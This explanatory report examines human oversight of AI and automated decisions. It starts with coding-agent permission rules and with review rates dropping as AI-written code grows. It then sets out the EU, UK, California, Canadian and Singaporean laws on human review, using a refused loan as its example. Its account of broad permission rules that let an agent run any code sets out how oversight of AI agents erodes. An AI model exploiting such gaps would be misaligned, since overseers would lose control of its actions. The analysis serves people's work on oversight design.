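A user who clicks "don't ask again" to save time one afternoon may give the agent that permission for months. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

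Many of the rules allow much more than they appear to. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python to run. A Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere, so Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent. Auto mode suspends these rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode, and by then she may have long forgotten writing them.

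This doesn't prove that the users were careless, since someone working on a disposable copy of a project may have little to lose. But a rule written for that copy can also apply to valuable work, and the company may not know the rule exists. The retailer should give every such permission an owner and an expiry date, and count these permissions each month, as it does errors.

Some engineers reduce an agent's autonomy when the stakes rise. Vorwerck describes one at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. At Garner Health, a manager has set the agent to require approval before it messages other people. These are customer stories on Anthropic's website, so they show that selective control is practical but don't show that it is common.

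### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Oversight can also shrink when the amount of work to review grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was proposing 44.3 code changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume of code changes had grown 3.1-fold, while its pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

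The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Together with the growth in volume, these percentages give a rough picture of where the extra work went.

| What happened to the change | For every 100 changes before | For the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
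| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, so total human review did not fall, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated review covered many of these changes, as its share of all changes rose from about 19% to 84%.

Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain. Much of the earlier human review may have added little, or the costs may take longer than ten months to appear. The study can't show which is right.

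The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already lower in early 2024, which suggests that part of the difference predates AI agents.

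He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. The retailer faces the same choice if its 10,000 daily requests become 30,000. With the same clerks, it can either choose a smaller share to review based on risk or let the backlog determine which requests get reviewed.

### Reviewers who lose the skill to take over

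Reducing an AI system's autonomy works only if people can still do the tasks they take back. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes away the routine tasks on which operators practise, so they may need more training than before, even though they do less of the work.

Some of the people Bosch and colleagues interviewed think this is already happening with generative AI. An engineering lead at a bank said employees who hand their core thinking to AI lose the ability to judge its output. Another interviewee said senior engineers become more productive with AI while juniors become less effective, which could leave too few people to replace the seniors. These impressions from a few experienced people are plausible, but the study didn't test anyone's skills, so it doesn't show how quickly skill fades or how much practice would preserve it.

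The retailer could check whether its own clerks are losing skill by sending a random 1% of ordinary returns, or 80 a day, to clerks who decide them without seeing the assistant's answer. At two minutes each, that takes less than three hours. The clerks stay in practice, new employees learn what a normal claim looks like, and every disagreement with the assistant is worth auditing. If a second reviewer finds that the clerks are wrong in a growing share of these disagreements, the retailer should retrain them before relying on them to take over.

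## Laws that require human review

A retailer is fairly free to decide who checks its refunds, but a lender that turns down a loan application may be legally required to involve a person. Laws that require human review differ in which outputs they cover and in how much a person has to do for it to count as a review. Some require a person to act before an output takes effect, while others require only that a person be able to step in.

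### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Baum and Laux note that many read this article as requiring a gate, because a decision that needs a person isn't solely automated. But the article allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The reviewer is then a switch, who acts after the decision and only if the person asks.

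An automated decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if a person merely signs it or routinely applies the machine's answer. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the score to the applicant, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

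A bank employee who has to sign every refusal is a gate by Baum and Laux's test, but under the judgment the score can still be the legal decision if she nearly always follows it. Baum and Laux accept that their test doesn't settle what counts as a decision in law.

The court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". If a lender's employees review 1,000 applicants with scores below the cut-off and approve five, that suggests the employees rely heavily on the score, although a very accurate score would also lead to few overrides. The lender would have a better defence if it could show that its employees had looked at evidence the score left out, such as payslips, and that this evidence sometimes changed the result.

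### What counts as a review in the UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The Act doesn't specify how long a review must take or how often a reviewer should disagree, but ministers can define what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

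The UK allows most solely automated decisions. The main restrictions cover decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, the company has to tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. These safeguards largely replace an earlier requirement for human involvement before the decision was made.

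California's privacy regulator gives a more exact definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. Technology falls outside the rules if a person is sufficiently involved, which requires three things:

- She knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information.
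- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people beforehand, explain the technology's role on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. California thus doesn't always require a gate or a switch, but a business with either has fewer duties.

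This gives companies an incentive to overstate human involvement. A company whose employee glances at each refusal can skip the notices by telling the regulator that a person makes the decision. The definition helps only if the regulator asks for evidence, such as how long reviews take and which documents employees open.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's "high-risk" class includes many uses of AI in hiring, education, credit and policing. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the class depends on what the system is for, so a provider can't avoid it just by adding a human reviewer. The provider also can't avoid it by splitting the system into parts that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess the parts together if they jointly influence a decision about someone. It applies the same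 principle to linked AI agents.

A provider may still use human involvement to show that a system is exempt because it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as converting application forms into a standard format. The exemption isn't available if the system profiles people.

Article 14 sets out what oversight of a high-risk system has to make possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

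- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

These are mostly powers to stop or override the system, and none of them requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Under Article 14 alone, a lender could release thousands of credit decisions if its overseers could monitor and reverse them and this oversight was proportionate to the risk. The GDPR might still require a person to make each of those decisions.

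The Act requires the provider, which develops the system, to make oversight possible, and the deployer, which uses it, to supply the overseers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, overseers need competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses certain serious risks. A bank that buys a well-designed scoring system but gives its overseers no time to look at the results would fall short of its own duties as a deployer.

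It is harder to say how well the overseers must perform. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course, but needs an experiment to find out whether they notice bad outputs. Trained people often miss them, so a regulator that relied on checklists would probably approve a lot of ineffective oversight.

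### Two people for one biometric match

Article 14 does require human review of matches made by remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other features with a database, usually from a distance and without their active participation. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. For example, if a football club's camera system matches a visitor to a banned fan, at least two people must confirm the match before a steward turns the visitor away.

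If each person catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 96%. But both will struggle with the same blurred photo, and the second may relax if she knows the first has already said yes. If she just copies his answer, the catch rate stays at 80%. The club should therefore hide the first answer from the second reviewer. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, which makes complete independence less likely.

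The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest, so some of the people with the most to lose may get the least protection. The argument for the exception is that police looking for an armed suspect may not have time for a second person to check a match. That argument is much weaker for an asylum case that will take months.

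### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The Act's duties on high-risk systems, including Article 14 and its two-person check, do not apply yet. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, they were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

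The regulation cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. These standards would give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, when the timeline was last updated. The rest were still in development.

The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private companies have no such deadline. A bank could therefore install a scoring model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never have to make it comply with Article 14. This gives the bank a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make the model fairer.

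### Denials that need a clinician

Some laws require a person to make the decision when a request is refused, but not when it is approved. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, software used by health insurers may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Texas and Arizona passed similar limits in 2025.

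An insurer can let software approve a request in full but has to escalate anything less. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests a day, the software would approve 850 in full, approve 50 for less than the doctor asked and refuse 100. The insurer can release the 850, while a clinician decides the other 150. A patient who gets ten sessions of physiotherapy instead of 20 has had her care modified, so the escalation rule has to compare what the software would grant with what the doctor requested. A search for the word "denied" would miss the 50 partial approvals.

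It makes sense to treat refusals and approvals differently because mistakes in each affect different people. If the software approves unnecessary treatment, the insurer usually bears most of the cost, so it has a strong reason to look for the error. If the software refuses necessary treatment, the patient is harmed and may not know how to appeal. An insurer that set its review thresholds based only on its own costs would review too few refusals.

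The rule also makes refusals take more of clinicians' time. If each review takes ten minutes, the 150 cases need 25 hours a day. The insurer can save more than eight of those hours by letting the software approve the 50 most doubtful cases. That helps patients whose claims are valid, but it also lets through some treatment that is useless or even harmful. The rule works best where a wrong approval rarely hurts the person who asked for it.

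Escalating a request can also break this law if no clinician is available to review it, because the delay leaves the patient untreated, just as a refusal by the software would. The insurer needs enough clinicians to meet the separate legal deadlines for answering requests.

A clinician can sign a refusal without considering the claim. In 2023, before the California law, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. Nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so the California law's list of what the clinician must consider directly addresses this kind of review.

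### Rules that scale with impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the human role on how much a decision could affect people. It binds federal departments and agencies when they use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels.

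| Level | Typical effect on people | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

Level III requires a person to make the final decision and level II doesn't, so the scoring matters a great deal. Level III begins just above 50% of the maximum raw impact score on the questionnaire. A department that reports enough safeguards, such as data checks and consultation, can deduct 15% from its raw score. A system at 55% would then drop to level II, and the requirement would no longer apply. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable in general, but better data doesn't make a wrong decision easier to reverse.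 The department also answers the questionnaire about its own system, although it has to publish the result.

Singapore's voluntary 2026 framework for AI agents recommends human approval at significant checkpoints. These checkpoints can differ between actions by the same agent, whereas Canada assigns a level to a whole system. Singapore's approach therefore suits an agent that both answers questions and makes payments.

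But checkpoints based on actions can miss refusals, because turning down an applicant moves no money and deletes no records. If a lender's only checkpoint is "payments above $5,000", its agent will stop for review before granting a large loan but will refuse one without asking anyone. The lender has to list refusals separately as high-stakes outputs.

### One refused loan

Suppose a nurse applies online for a €10,000 loan to replace her car. A credit bureau gives her a score of 41 out of 100, and the lender's cut-off is 50. A loan officer sees the score and a button marked "confirm refusal", and clicks the button after 20 seconds. The nurse's score is low because she missed payments during a long illness, but she has been back at work for a year. The table shows how the rules in each place would apply to this case in December 2026.

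| Rule | Does it cover this refusal? | What it requires of a person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Very probably, because the officer added nothing | To decide properly, or to review on request if an exception applies |
| EU consumer credit directive | Yes, where national law has put it into effect | To review on request, even if a person took part in the refusal |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not before December 2027 | To be able to monitor, override and stop the system |
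| UK data law | Very probably, for the same reason as the GDPR | To review on request |
| California's automated decision rules | Usually not | Nothing |
| Canada's directive | No, because the lender is private | Nothing |
| Singapore's framework | Only if the lender follows it voluntarily | To approve at the checkpoints the lender has set |

In the EU, the nurse can challenge both the lender and the bureau. If the lender relies heavily on the score, the bureau has made an automated decision and needs a legal basis for it. The bureau can't easily use the contract exception, because she was seeking a contract with the lender. In its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment, the Court of Justice added that she can demand an understandable explanation of how the company used her data to reach the result, and that a bare formula isn't enough.

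The EU's consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, may help her more. It gives her a right to human intervention whenever the credit assessment "involves" automated processing, so the lender can't avoid this duty by pointing to the officer's click. She can ask for an explanation, describe her illness and have the lender review its decision.

The AI Act will eventually treat the scoring system as high-risk because such systems determine people's access to "financial resources or essential services", according to the Act's explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the Act protects individuals, and the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems that assess only companies from this category, even when they look at an owner who backs the company's loan. If the nurse ran an agency and borrowed through it, she would have less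 protection if the loan were refused, though the refusal might feel the same to her.

California's regulator lists lending as a significant decision, but the state's privacy act exempts most lenders' data on loan applicants because a federal financial privacy law covers it. Federal credit law entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, but not to a human review. Like the rule on medical care, it treats refusals and approvals unequally, since a lender doesn't have to give reasons for an approval. But approving an unaffordable loan can also harm a borrower, so a lender that escalated only refusals would miss some serious mistakes.

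Reviewing every refusal takes far more staff time than reviewing only on request. If the lender refuses 200 applicants a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all takes about 67 hours, or more than eight full-time officers. If only one applicant in ten asks for a review, a single officer can do the work. But if 20 of the 200 refusals are wrong, and those applicants are no more likely to ask than the rest, 18 of the 20 never get a review. The lender could reduce that number by telling each applicant the main reason for the refusal and offering a review in the same message. The nurse, for example, would then recognise that her missed payments had an explanation.

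The officer's work doesn't count as a review anywhere unless she has the nurse's payslips, an account of what the score leaves out, enough time to read them, and the authority to lend to someone below the cut-off. If company policy forbids her to approve a score of 41, the cut-off determines the outcome, however long she spends on the file.

### The case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws requiring human review can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the promise of a human safeguard makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms that are faulty or shouldn't be used at all.

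On this view, the loan officer is worse than useless, because she doesn't correct the score but the lender can point to her when someone complains. She may also become what Chiodo and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs responsibility for a system's failure and so helps a faulty system survive. They add that if the officer contributes at many stages, outsiders can follow the reasoning more easily but will find it harder to tell whether she or the machine was responsible for the result.

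Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. For the loan score, this would mean testing before launch whether officers can recognise unjust refusals.

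Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise lawmakers for adding a person to algorithmic decisions without working out what that person should do. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers expect a combination to have the strengths of both, but it can have weaknesses that neither has alone. Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether people or algorithms should decide, but they want the law to state the person's role, and they distinguish nine such roles.

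| Role | What it would mean for the refused loan |
|---|---|
| Corrective | The officer spots errors, bias or circumstances such as the illness |
| Resilience | She keeps lending going, or halts it safely, when the system fails |
| Justificatory | She gives reasons that make the refusal legitimate |
| Dignitary | She hears the nurse out, so that a machine isn't all the nurse deals with |
| Accountability | She answers for the decision |
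| Stand-in | Her presence shows that a human is still involved |
| Friction | She slows the process down |
| "Warm body" | She keeps a job that automation might remove |
| Interface | She helps the nurse use and understand the system |

The officer's 20-second click fills only a few of these roles. It makes her answerable, keeps her employed and lets the lender claim that a human was involved. She would need evidence and time to fill the corrective role, and she would have to talk with the applicant to fill the dignitary role, even if the decision stayed the same. The roles can also conflict. An officer who has to explain refusals to upset applicants may start defending the refusals, which makes her less likely to notice the wrong ones.

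A mandate is easier to test if it states the human's role. If the law gives the officer the job of correcting errors, a regulator can ask how many she corrects. If it requires only "human oversight", as many policies do, almost any arrangement complies. Article 14 defines the role better than most because it names risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and lists what the overseer must be able to do, but it sets no level of performance.

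### The case for keeping them

Green's evidence is strongest against relying on people to catch errors routinely, and later experiments, including the European Commission's study of recruiters and bankers, mostly support his findings. But several of the nine roles don't depend on people catching most errors. The model had no information about the nurse's illness, so she needs someone who can listen to her and change the result. A public review of the scoring system before launch wouldn't have uncovered her case.

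Mandates also give reviewers leverage they might otherwise lack. An officer who wants more than 20 seconds for a review can point to the law when her manager objects. A lender that must pay for real reviews also has a reason to improve a score that produces too many bad refusals. Without the mandate, the lender could remove the officer and keep using the same score.

The SCHUFA judgment weakens the claim that a token human reviewer always shields an automated system from legal scrutiny, since the court examined the credit score itself and not only the bank's decision. But this protection came slowly, and only because one applicant went to court.

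Green's remedy and the mandates can work together. A legislature could keep the right to a human review and also require the lender to show that its reviews correct wrong decisions. The lender might plant known errors in its officers' queue each quarter and report what share the officers catch. If they caught only a fifth, the lender would have to give them better evidence or more time, or stop using the score to refuse people.
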